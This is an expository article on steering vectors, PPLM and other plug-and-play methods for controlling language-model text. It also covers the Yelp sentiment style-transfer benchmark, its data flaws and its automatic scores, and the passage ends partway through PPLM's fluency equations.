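# Plug-and-play control of text generation with steering vectors, and the Yelp sentiment benchmark

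## Controlling a language model without retraining it

A language model is a program that continues text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal state as it generates text, to give the text a chosen property, such as positive sentiment. The trained model itself doesn't change. Methods of this kind date from 2019. Researchers often tested them on short customer reviews from the website Yelp, where success meant turning a complaint into praise or the reverse.

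### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, smaller pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding rule picks one, appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

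$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Inside the model, each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, steered, this vector has 768 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what each layer does as two additions. An attention block gathers information from this and earlier positions in the text and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block then computes a further update from the vector at that one position, and adds that too. The vector as it stands at a given layer and token position is the activation, or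 hidden state. After the last layer the model multiplies the activation at the latest position by a matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The layers already add vectors to a running total, and steering adds one more. If $h$ is an activation and $v$ is a steering vector, the steered activation is $h + \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the steering strength. The later layers then compute from the steered activation.

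The decoding rule also shapes the text. Suppose the text so far is "the desserts were very" and only two continuations exist, "bland" with a logit of 2 and "tasty" with a logit of 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "bland" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "tasty" in roughly one run out of four. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual refinements of sampling in *Beyond Tokens*. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. They also note that greedy text tends to be repetitive, and that a greedy choice can miss a better continuation that starts with a less probable word.

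The effect of steering on text depends on the decoding method. Suppose a model is choosing between "tasty", with a logit of 1, and one other word, with a logit of 2. If an intervention raises the logit of "tasty" to 1.5, its probability rises from 27% to 38%, so it appears more often in sampled text. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, doesn't switch to "tasty" until its logit passes 2. Subramani and colleagues used greedy decoding because they wanted to recover exact sentences. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, sampled from the ten most probable tokens. If steering changes text abruptly in one experiment and gradually in another, the decoding method may be part of the reason.

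### Writing new text and rewriting old text

An attribute is the property that someone wants to control, such as positive or negative sentiment, formality, topic or toxicity. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, however, use the word only for the value a style takes, so formality is a style and "informal" is an attribute. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, distinguish attribute control, which they also call soft control, from hard control over the content.

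Controlling an attribute can mean two different tasks. Controlled generation means writing new text that has the attribute $a$. The model should sample from $p(x \mid a)$ instead of $p(x)$, and the text should remain as fluent and varied as before. Style transfer means rewriting an existing sentence $t$ to have a desired attribute $s$, producing a new sentence $t'$ from $p(t' \mid s, t)$. Troiano and colleagues consider a transfer successful if the attribute has changed, the content has not, and the result reads as if a person had written it.

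In controlled generation toward positive sentiment, a model might receive only the first two words of "the desserts were very bland" and could continue in any favourable way. "The desserts came with free coffee and a view of the harbour" would be a full success. In style transfer, the model receives the whole sentence and must make it positive while keeping its content. Subramani and colleagues obtained "the desserts were very tasty", which is about as good as one can hope for. "The staff were lovely" is fluent and positive, but it fails as a transfer because it no longer mentions the desserts.

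Scores for controlled generation and for rewriting are not interchangeable, because a text can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Dathathri and colleagues gave their system the opening "The chicken". When set to positive, it went on to praise a moist and perfectly cooked dish. When set to negative, it began "The chickenpox epidemic may be over but the flu is about to get worse." That counts as a success in controlled generation because the text is negative, but it would be useless as a rewrite of a restaurant review.

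Sentiment is an awkward example of a style, and *Text Style Transfer* (2020) calls it arguable whether it is one. Changing "bland" to "tasty" in a review changes what the reader learns about the desserts, so style transfer can only preserve the content that doesn't depend on sentiment. *Revision in Continuous Space* (2019) makes this division explicit by breaking down the sentence "the salads are fresh and delicious" into positive sentiment, a length of seven tokens and the subject noun "salads". A new sentence should have the required attributes and keep as much of the rest as possible, but the definition doesn't specify how much is enough.

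### Four places where control can act

A developer who wants favourable text about desserts can change the model's weights, its prompt, its activations or its output probabilities.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and fine-tuning changes them through further training. Dathathri and colleagues compared their method with systems including a GPT-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write positive text, using reinforcement learning (training by reward). It could be used only in the positive half of the sentiment test, because negative text would have required another training run and another copy of the model.

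The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write. A user can control the output through a prompt such as "Write an enthusiastic review of the desserts", without technical access to the model. Small changes in wording can change the result considerably, a known weakness that Wang and colleagues call prompt sensitivity. A soft prompt uses a short series of trained vectors, placed before the input embeddings, in place of written text.

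Steering vectors control a language model by changing its activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations as it continued the words "I hate you because". The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever", whereas the unsteered model continued with an insult.

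A language model computes its output probabilities last, after all the layers have run, and the simplest way to control them is to add a bias to single tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's programming interfaces, describes a setting called logit_bias, which takes a number between −100 and 100 for each listed token and adds it to that token's logit before sampling. In the dessert example, a bias of 2 on "tasty" would reverse the odds, raising the word's probability from 27% to 73%. But the same bias would apply at every position, including in a sentence such as "I had hoped for something tasty". More elaborate methods recompute the adjustment at each step. Wang and colleagues describe DExperts, which runs one model that favours wanted text and another that favours unwanted text, then raises the probability of tokens that are likely under the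 first model and unlikely under the second.

A vector added in a middle layer might avoid the problem with a fixed logit bias, because the remaining layers combine the vector with the context before the model computes its logits. The same vector for positive sentiment could make "tasty" more likely after "desserts" and "friendly" more likely after "waiter". Experiments are needed to test whether this happens reliably.

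Other authors classify these methods differently. Turner and colleagues treat soft prompts as a separate category, for a total of five. Wang and colleagues list three kinds of control for a model already in use (prompting, latent space manipulation and decoding), but they include ROME, which edits stored facts by rewriting feed-forward weights, under latent space manipulation. If methods are grouped by whether the model stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, ROME belongs with the methods that change weights.

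### What counts as plug-and-play

A controller is plug-and-play if a user can attach it to a frozen model, swap it for another, or remove it without retraining the model. Dathathri and colleagues, who brought the phrase from image generation to language models, used it to exclude methods in which "the entire model needs to be separately fine-tuned for each specific attribute". They also excluded CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with more than 50 control codes, which are labels that a user places in front of the text. Users can easily switch between these codes, but adding a new one requires more training. Dathathri and colleagues' own system meets the definition, and setting the controller's strength to zero restores the original model.

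A controller that needs labelled examples still qualifies as plug-and-play, because the examples are used to build the controller and don't change the model. The number of examples needed varies widely. Subramani and colleagues computed their sentiment direction from 100 labelled sentences for each of the two sentiments, while the method of Turner and colleagues uses a single pair of prompts.

A training run of the controller's own does not disqualify it either. The reason that such a run can be small lies in a rule of probability that Dathathri and colleagues took as their starting point:

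$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The frozen language model supplies $p(x)$, the probability of the text. Control also requires $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a given text has the attribute, which a small classifier can estimate. "Plug and Play Language Models" steered a 345-million-parameter language model with the gradients of a classifier that had about a thousand trainable parameters per attribute. Soft prompts also count as plug-and-play control because they leave the language model's weights fixed. Strictly, so do adapters, small trained modules that a developer inserts into a network whose original weights stay fixed, but that technique is usually called adapter-based fine-tuning, so the boundary between plug-and-play control and fine-tuning is not sharp.

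Only someone who runs the model can apply a steering vector, because doing so requires access to the model's activations. OpenAI's reference page, which covers models up to GPT-6 Astra, lists settings for messages, temperature and token biases, but none for reading or changing activations. Some services also don't let customers adjust output probabilities. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for reasoning models listed temperature, top-p and logit_bias among the unsupported settings. Customers of such a service can control the model with little besides the prompt. A steering vector still meets the definition of plug-and-play, which concerns the relation between controller and model.

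Anyone with the hardware can steer a model whose weights are downloadable. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents an add-on for vLLM, a program for serving such models, that lets users set the vector, layers and strength for each request. A hosted service can offer something similar. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, did so with Ember, an interface to models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire has since withdrawn support for at least part of this work. A February 2026 update at the top of its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* marks the demonstration and programming interfaces as deprecated.

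A plug-and-play controller leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it may still do heavy computation at every token, and it may not work with other models. A steering vector made for one model does not carry over to another. The smallest GPT-2 has activations of 768 numbers and the largest has 1,600, and even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the same direction to mean the same thing in both models. An ordinary written prompt is also plug-and-play, so the property distinguishes steering from fine-tuning but gives no reason to prefer steering to prompting.

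### Two meanings of "steering vector"

The term "steering vector" has changed its meaning since it was introduced. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recalls coining it with colleagues for a vector that, when added to a frozen model with greedy decoding, made the model produce one exact sentence. Each sentence needed its own vector, found by optimisation. Subramani and other colleagues had already found such vectors for recurrent networks, an older design, in 2019, before the name existed. Dathathri and colleagues mentioned that work in passing the same year, calling it "interesting but tangential".

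In 2023, Turner and colleagues reused the term "steering vector" for the vector difference between "Love" and "Hate", which is not tied to a particular sentence and needs no optimisation. As Subramani acknowledges in a footnote, people now mostly use the term for a vector that shifts whatever the model writes toward a concept or attribute. The original kind can be called a "sentence vector" and the later kind an "attribute vector", with "steering vector" covering both.

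The rewritten dessert sentence used one vector of each kind. Subramani and colleagues first found a sentence vector for "the desserts were very bland", then added an attribute vector computed from the sentence vectors of other reviews. Evidence about one kind of vector does not carry over to the other. The 2022 experiments reproduced given sentences almost perfectly, which shows that a vector can make a frozen model produce one particular output. The results on how well a vector can make arbitrary text more positive are much less clear-cut.

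## The Yelp sentiment data and what its scores measure

The complaint about bland desserts is typical of the sentences researchers have used to test sentiment control since 2017. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) built the collection from Yelp restaurant reviews, using the customers' star ratings as labels. They counted reviews with more than three stars as positive and those with fewer than three as negative. They then split the reviews into sentences and gave each sentence its review's label.

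They called this last step "clearly an oversimplification", because a review also contains background. "We went on a Tuesday" is neutral, but in a one-star review it gets labeled negative. Long reviews contain more background, so Shen and colleagues dropped every review of more than 10 sentences. They then dropped every remaining sentence of more than 15 words, which left 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences. They also replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times with a single marker for unknown words, which cut the vocabulary to about 10,000 words.

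### Learning to rewrite without pairs

The Yelp collection has a set of negative sentences and a set of positive ones, but it doesn't pair any sentence with a version that expresses the opposite sentiment. A complaint about bland desserts, for example, has no counterpart that praises them in otherwise similar words. Researchers call this non-parallel data. Translation systems, by contrast, usually learn from pairs, such as a French sentence and its English version.

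Shen and colleagues' answer was the cross-aligned autoencoder. It has an encoder $E$, which turns a sentence and its sentiment label into a vector meant to hold only the content, and a generator $G$, which writes a sentence from a content vector and a label. With the original label, the generator should reproduce the original sentence, and the training procedure can check that directly. With the opposite label there is no correct answer to check against, so Shen and colleagues compared whole populations. They trained a third network, a discriminator, to distinguish real positive sentences from negative sentences that the system had made positive, while training the encoder and generator to make the two indistinguishable. A second discriminator did the same in the other direction. With $L_{\text{rec}}$ for the reconstruction error and $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the errors of the discriminators $D_1$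 and $D_2$, the training problem is:

$$\min_{E,\,G}\ \max_{D_1,\,D_2}\ \; L_{\text{rec}} - L_1 - L_2$$

Picking a word is an all-or-nothing step, so the training signal cannot pass backwards through it. The generator therefore received a mixture of words, weighted heavily toward the most likely one, as its next input instead of a single word, and the discriminators compared sequences of hidden states instead of finished text.

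The method assumes that the positive and negative sentences discuss the same things in the same proportions. Even if they do, matching the two sets overall doesn't ensure that each output keeps the content of its own input. A system could turn complaints about desserts into praise for the parking, and complaints about parking into praise for the desserts, and still produce a convincing set of positive sentences. The reconstruction term discourages this but doesn't rule it out. Given "we sit down and we got some really slow and lazy service", the cross-aligned autoencoder wrote "we went down and we were a good, friendly food".

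### Data sets that share a name

That last example comes from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018), which released the version of the data that most later work uses. This version has 270,000 positive and 180,000 negative training sentences, 2,000 of each for development and 500 of each for testing. Li and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to rewrite all 1,000 test sentences, with instructions to flip the sentiment and keep the content. Researchers could then compare a system's output with these rewrites, although only for testing.

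One reference rewrite per sentence is a limited standard, since "the desserts were delicious" and "the desserts were very tasty" are equally good answers. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019), Luo, Li and colleagues judged that a single reference made automatic evaluation less reliable, and hired crowdworkers to write three more for each test sentence, bringing the total to four.

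This data set is easy to confuse with a much larger Yelp data set that Zhang and colleagues compiled in 2015. *Emotions are Subtle* (2021) gives the larger set's size as 1,569,264 reviews, labelled on a five-point scale. It labels whole reviews rather than sentences and doesn't include the human rewrites. *Prompt-Based Editing for Text Style Transfer* (2023) and *Prompt-and-Rerank* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky, 2022) both credit a test set of 500 positive and 500 negative sentences to Zhang and colleagues, so anyone who followed those citations to repeat the experiments would find the wrong data.

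### Deleting and replacing the sentiment words

Li and colleagues also proposed a simpler way to rewrite the sentences. They had noticed that a few words often express the sentiment of a short review sentence, and that the other words help determine what should replace them. For example, a negative review could complete "the chicken was" with "bland" but not with "rude".

Their method first looks for phrases of up to four words that are much more common in one pile than in the other. For a phrase $u$ and a sentiment $a$, with $a'$ as the opposite sentiment, the score on the Yelp data is

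$$s(u, a) = \frac{\text{count}(u, a) + 1}{\text{count}(u, a') + 1}$$

and a phrase counts as a sentiment marker if its score is above 15. A phrase that occurs 95 times in negative sentences and 5 times in positive ones scores 96/6, or 16, and just qualifies. The system deletes the markers from the input and searches the opposite pile for a sentence whose remaining words are similar. It takes the markers from the sentence it finds, and a small recurrent network combines them with the words left over from the input. Li and colleagues called this full system DeleteAndRetrieve. They also tested cruder versions, including TemplateBased, which pastes the new markers into the gaps, and RetrieveOnly, which returns the retrieved sentence as it stands.

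Li and colleagues used the human rewrites to check whether people, like the system, keep content words and change sentiment words. On average, people kept 61% of the words that the system marked as content and changed 72% of those it marked as sentiment. Most of the exceptions were harmless, such as dropping "whole" from "whole experience" or keeping "like" when changing "don't like" to "like".

Crowdworkers then rated the outputs for 400 test sentences, from 1 to 5, on grammar, preserved content and match with the target sentiment. Li and colleagues (2018) called an output successful if it scored 4 or 5 on all three. DeleteAndRetrieve succeeded on 29% of the Yelp sentences, RetrieveOnly on 25%, TemplateBased on 21% and the cross-aligned autoencoder on 14%. The human rewrites succeeded on only 75%, which suggests that some of the sentences have no good opposite.

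### The automatic scores

Human ratings cost money, so most comparisons rely on automatic scores. Transfer accuracy is the share of rewritten sentences that a separate classifier assigns to the target sentiment. The classifier is trained on the same inherited labels. Shen and colleagues used one that was 97.4% accurate on ordinary Yelp sentences.

BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures the overlap of word sequences between two texts. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the comparison text. BLEU is the geometric mean of $p_1$ to $p_4$, multiplied by a penalty $B$ for outputs that are too short, and it usually runs from 0 to 100:

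$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

"The desserts were very tasty" shares four of its five words with "the desserts were very bland". It also shares three of its four two-word sequences, two of its three three-word sequences and one of its two four-word sequences. Multiplying these four fractions gives 0.2, whose fourth root is 0.67, so the score is 67. Changing any of the three middle words instead would break both four-word sequences and reduce the score to zero. Evaluations usually avoid such zeros by adding up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the score.

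BLEU can compare a system's output with the source sentence or with a human rewrite. Researchers in this area call the first score self-BLEU and use it as a sign of preserved content. (Elsewhere, self-BLEU means the similarity among a model's own outputs.) The second score is higher when the output keeps what people kept and, to some extent, when it changes what they changed.

Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. A language model assigns a probability to each token of the output, and

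$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Lower is supposed to be better, but the number depends heavily on which model computes it. Lee (2020), in *Stable Style Transformer*, scored the output of TemplateBased at 376 with an off-the-shelf GPT-2 and at 3,258 with a smaller model fine-tuned on the review data.

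### Two systems that do nothing useful

A system that returns its input unchanged has a self-BLEU of 100, the best possible score. Its transfer accuracy comes entirely from the classifier's mistakes. A classifier that labels 97.4% of ordinary sentences correctly assigns the other 2.6% to the opposite sentiment, which is the target, so the system's transfer accuracy would be 2.6%. Measured values for copied input are close to this. Lee found 3.5%, and *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (Pang, 2019) reports 2.4%.

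BLEU against human rewrites does not expose the copying either; only transfer accuracy does. In Pang's comparison, the unchanged sentences scored 31.4 BLEU and the best real system scored 22.5. People change little when they flip the sentiment of a short sentence, so the original is already close to what they wrote. Unchanged sentences also score as more fluent than the human rewrites. *Revision in Continuous Space* reports a perplexity of 22.9 for the unchanged sentences and 76.9 for the rewrites.

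Suppose a system answers every negative sentence with "i love this place". Any working classifier calls that positive, so transfer accuracy is about 100%. The sentence is so ordinary that its perplexity should be low, but self-BLEU is close to zero. The same line would have zero accuracy on positive inputs, so a complete system needs a second line, such as "i hate this place". RetrieveOnly similarly returns a real review sentence that has the right sentiment but may have little to do with the input. Lee measured its transfer accuracy at 98.4% and its self-BLEU at 0.9.

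Each useless system fails badly on one score, so reporting accuracy and self-BLEU together is enough to detect either one, but not a mixture of the two. A system that copied half of its inputs and answered the rest with the canned lines would have a transfer accuracy of about 51% and, by a rough calculation, a self-BLEU of about 50. MultiDecoder (46.4% and 40.8) and UnpairedRL (47.7% and 42.3), two of the published systems that Lee tested, do worse than that on both scores.

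In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) applied a subtler version of the trick to real systems. They replaced each output the classifier rejected with a copy of an accepted output for a different sentence, choosing the one that overlapped most with the rejected output's input. Accuracy rose to 100% and BLEU against human rewrites also rose, while self-BLEU stayed within the range that retraining the same system produces.

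They also found that retraining one system from scratch could change its accuracy by up to 5 percentage points and its self-BLEU by up to 8 points, enough to reorder many published rankings. A gain of two or three points from a single training run on these data is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

### Where the scores and people disagree

The scores and human judges already disagreed in the first experiment on the data. Shen and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one by Hu and colleagues, which uses a sentiment classifier to guide training directly. The earlier system had higher transfer accuracy, 83.5% to 78.4%, and human judges also rated its output as more fluent and more often of the right sentiment. But when the judges saw each source sentence beside the two outputs and had to say which kept the meaning and reversed the sentiment, the systems did about equally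 well, at 41.0% for Hu and colleagues' system and 41.5% for Shen and colleagues' cross-aligned autoencoder. The outputs for "my goodness it was so gross" show why. The earlier system wrote "my husband 's steak was phenomenal", and the cross-aligned one wrote "my goodness was so awesome". The steak sentence is better English and more clearly positive, but it doesn't preserve the meaning of the source sentence.

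The 41.5% is not comparable with the 14% that the same system got from Li and colleagues' raters, because the first figure comes from judges comparing two outputs and the second counts outputs that got high marks on three scales. Li and colleagues also found that raters judge a sentence largely relative to the others they see with it, which is a reason to rate all systems in one batch.

Human rewrites make a good test of the automatic scores, because any sensible measure should put them near the top. By transfer accuracy they often come out below the machines. Luo and colleagues measured 74.0% for the human rewrites, 89.0% for DeleteAndRetrieve and 96.0% for RetrieveOnly. They suggest that a person often changes only a word or two, and that such small edits can mislead a classifier. Several evaluations have scored the same reference points:

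| Evaluation | Rewrites per sentence used for BLEU | Unchanged input: accuracy, BLEU | Human rewrites: accuracy | DeleteAndRetrieve: accuracy, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 | – | – | 88.7%, 8.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | 4 | – | 74.0% | 89.0%, 31.1 |
| Pang | 1 | 2.4%, 31.4 | – | 90.9%, 12.6 |
| *Revision in Continuous Space* | 1 (word pairs only) | 0.1%, 42.4 | 91.8% | 89.5%, 24.9 |
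| Lee | 2 | 3.5%, 21.0 | 72.8% and 77.0% | 87.7%, 9.8 |

DeleteAndRetrieve's accuracy barely changes between evaluations, but its BLEU score ranges from 8.4 to 31.1, depending on how many human rewrites the evaluators used as references and how they computed the score. The accuracy of the human rewrites ranges from 73% to 92%, and most of this variation must come from the classifiers. Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers used the same classifier, references and BLEU program.

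Luo and colleagues trained a system on the scores themselves, using a classifier and a measure of preserved content as rewards. When they trained on these rewards alone, accuracy rose but the text got worse, with outputs such as "some really great and great service". They kept the text readable by mixing in ordinary training on sentence pairs that the system had generated. The resulting system, DualRL, had a 54% success rate in human evaluation, by the same three-scale definition that Li and colleagues used.

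On the Yelp data, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a system's transfer accuracy and its average human rating for sentiment. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.94 for content preservation but only 0.12 for grammar. These figures compare averages for whole systems, some of them very poor, and it is easy to tell a system that changes nothing from one that changes the sentiment.

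*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) later found much weaker support for automatic metrics when it compared them with human ratings of more recent systems, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. On English sentiment transfer, classifier accuracy correlated with human ratings of style at 0.51, self-BLEU with ratings of content at 0.24, and GPT-2 perplexity with ratings of fluency at 0.13. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, reached 0.92 for style but only 0.42 for content. Similarity between sentence embeddings did better on content, at 0.54. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 0.16 for style when it rated on a scale. A good enough language model can therefore replace the sentiment classifier, but content preservation remains hard to score.

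One problem with self-BLEU as a content score is that it falls whenever words change, including the words that had to change. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) introduces a test set that targets this weakness. Each source sentence has two rewrites, one that changes the style strongly but keeps the content, and another that stays closer to the original wording but contains a factual error. For "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the first rewrite is a warm sentence about the two presidents strengthening ties over lunch, while in the second the Chinese president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady. Many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgement on this set. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content score must account for the requested change.

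Researchers disagree about whether human rewrites solve the problem. Tikhonov and colleagues recommend adding BLEU against human rewrites to the usual scores, with several rewrites for each sentence. *TextSETTR* (2020) argues that self-BLEU is more informative for the sister data set of Amazon reviews, which has only one rewrite per sentence, because a successful transfer can look quite different from that single reference. The four rewrites now available for Yelp only partly answer this objection, and copying the input would still score well. Both kinds of BLEU should be read alongside transfer accuracy, and human ratings are better than either.

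### Flaws in the sentences themselves

Some errors come from the data and would remain even with a perfect metric. The oldest come from giving each sentence the label of its whole review. *Learning with Noisy Labels for Sentence-level Sentiment Classification* (2019) describes the same problem in other review data, where a positive review can contain negative or neutral sentences. Shen and colleagues removed 37 of the 500 sentences in their human evaluation, about 7%, because judges found them neutral. If a system is asked to make "we went on a Tuesday" positive, leaving the sentence unchanged counts as a failure, but adding an opinion invents content.

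The proportion of neutral sentences in the full data is uncertain. *DynaSent* (2020) has a different set of Yelp sentences, each labelled by people as positive, negative, mixed or neutral (no sentiment). In its first-round training set, 45,076 of 80,488 sentences (56%) were neutral. But *DynaSent* selected sentences that a sentiment model was likely to misclassify, so the rate among ordinary review sentences is probably lower.

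Most of the Yelp sentences that express sentiment do so in one or two words, so a simple classifier can separate the words to change from the words to keep. Pang calls the task "very idealized" for this reason. The separation is harder in other tasks, such as turning Dickens into modern prose, where the name "Oliver" is a strong statistical sign of Dickens but a good rewrite has to keep it. Replacing "bland" with "tasty" is therefore weak evidence that a method can control formality or politeness, whether it uses steering vectors or is one of the older systems.

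Even within Yelp, sentences without an obvious sentiment word are hard to handle. Luo and colleagues give the example "The only thing I was offered was a free dessert!!!", a complaint with no negative adjective. They also report that their system failed on "over cooked so badly that it was the consistency of canned tuna fish", which insults the dish by comparing it to tuna.

The data also covers a narrow domain, short English sentences about restaurants and other local businesses, and results may not carry over even to other reviews. Li and colleagues found that transfer accuracy correlated with human ratings of sentiment at 0.99 on Yelp but at −0.04 on the Amazon data. Some kinds of product get mostly good or mostly bad reviews, and the classifier became unreliable when a system wrote a negative sentence about a product that people usually praise.

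The text is also in lower case, with spaces around punctuation and inside contractions, as in "my bf was n't too pleased with the beans". This did not harm the recurrent networks of 2017, which were trained only on such text. It matters more for a frozen model such as GPT-2, which was trained mostly on ordinary web prose, because the model may imitate the formatting, and the formatting will raise perplexity. Suzgun and colleagues released a cleaned version alongside the original, with the spacing and tokenisation repaired. They did not correct the labels, though they found some that were wrong, as well as some incorrect pairs of sentence and rewrite.

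The sentences and rewrites have been public for years, so a language model trained on later web text may also have seen them during pretraining. Memorising the rewrites would give it an unfair advantage on BLEU. Suzgun and colleagues found that their models changed positive sentences to negative more successfully than the reverse, and listed bias in the pretraining text as one of three possible reasons. They didn't test for this bias or for memorised test sentences, so the size of the problem is unknown.

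Researchers were still using the Yelp data to test frozen models in the 2020s, including Subramani and colleagues in their 2022 steering experiments and Suzgun and colleagues in their work on prompting. Sentiment transfer was still a popular task in 2025, according to Mukherjee and colleagues, but newer audits go beyond the Yelp data. Mukherjee and colleagues' audit covers Hindi and Bengali as well as English, and Pauli and colleagues took the source sentences for their sentiment test from news headlines. Researchers are also still looking for a reliable measure of style. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (October 2026) evaluates metrics for text in a personal style across several languages.

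## Steering by classifier gradients during generation

Dathathri and colleagues built the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) in 2019. They took the name and the idea from an image generator by Nguyen and colleagues, which combined a general model of images with a classifier that could be swapped for another. PPLM uses a small attribute classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal state before every new token.

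### From a probability rule to a gradient

PPLM starts from the rule that $p(x \mid a)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. In the dessert example, the model gives "bland" a probability of 73% and "tasty" 27%. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence a 0.1 probability of being positive if it ends in "bland" and 0.9 if it ends in "tasty". The products are 0.073 for "bland" and 0.243 for "tasty", and dividing each by their sum raises the probability of "tasty" to 77%.

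Calculating it this way requires a classifier score for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. PPLM instead changes the model's internal state, using the gradient of the classifier's score. The gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise if each number in the state increased slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. Moving the state a short way in the direction of the gradient makes favourable tokens more probable without scoring each one.

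In logarithms, the rule becomes a sum:

$$\log p(x \mid a) = \log p(x) + \log p(a \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

A good update therefore has to raise the classifier's score while keeping the text probable under the original model. PPLM only approximates this goal, since it looks one token ahead and doesn't sample exactly from $p(x \mid a)$.

### One generation step

PPLM changes the stored keys and values of the text so far. In an attention block, every token has a key, which determines how much weight later positions give it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Programs that run transformers keep these vectors, $H_t$, in memory to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The next prediction depends on the earlier text only through $H_t$, so changing $H_t$ is enough to change what the model writes.

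Each generation step begins with an ordinary forward pass that yields the unsteered distribution $p_{t+1}$ over the next token. To steer sentiment, PPLM then scores the text with a single-layer classifier whose input is the average of the model's final hidden states, including the one for the next token. That token hasn't been chosen yet, and picking one would block the gradient, so PPLM feeds the model a mixture of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, as Dai and colleagues had done in a style-transfer system.

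PPLM adds a change $\Delta H_t$ to the store. The change starts at zero, and each update moves it along $G$, the gradient of the score $\log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)$ with respect to $\Delta H_t$:

$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}} = \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step's length. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.03 and $\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the gradient determines only the direction of the step, so every update moves each layer's stored vectors by 0.03 in total.

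PPLM repeats the update 3 to 10 times per token (10 for sentiment). A new forward pass with $H_t + \Delta H_t$ then gives the steered distribution $\tilde{p}_{t+1}$. PPLM corrects this distribution for fluency, samples a token, and repeats the process for the next one.

For topics, PPLM can do without a trained classifier. The user supplies a list of words $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and the score is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token:

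$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

Steering with a word list affects more than the use of the listed words. When steered with a list of science words, GPT-2 continued the prompt "The issue focused on" with a question that had puzzled philosophers, and only later used a word from the list, "laws".

### Keeping the text fluent

A classifier may give its highest scores to text that nobody would write, so unrestrained gradient steps soon produce nonsense. PPLM has two safeguards against this, but they fail when the step size is far too large. At ten times the usual step size for topics, steering with the science word list made GPT-2 continue "The potato" by repeating the word "experiment".

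One guard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the steered and original distributions it is

$$\text{KL}(\tilde{p} \,\|\, p) = \sum_i \tilde{p}_i \log \frac{\tilde{p}_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Dathathri and colleagues multiplied it by 0.01 and included it in the quantity whose gradient they followed. Each update then also pulls the predictions back toward those of the unsteered model.

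The other guard acts after the updates, when PPLM takes a weighted geometric mean of the old and new probabilities:

$$p_i^{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\; \tilde{p}_i^{\,g}\; p_i^{\,1-g}$$

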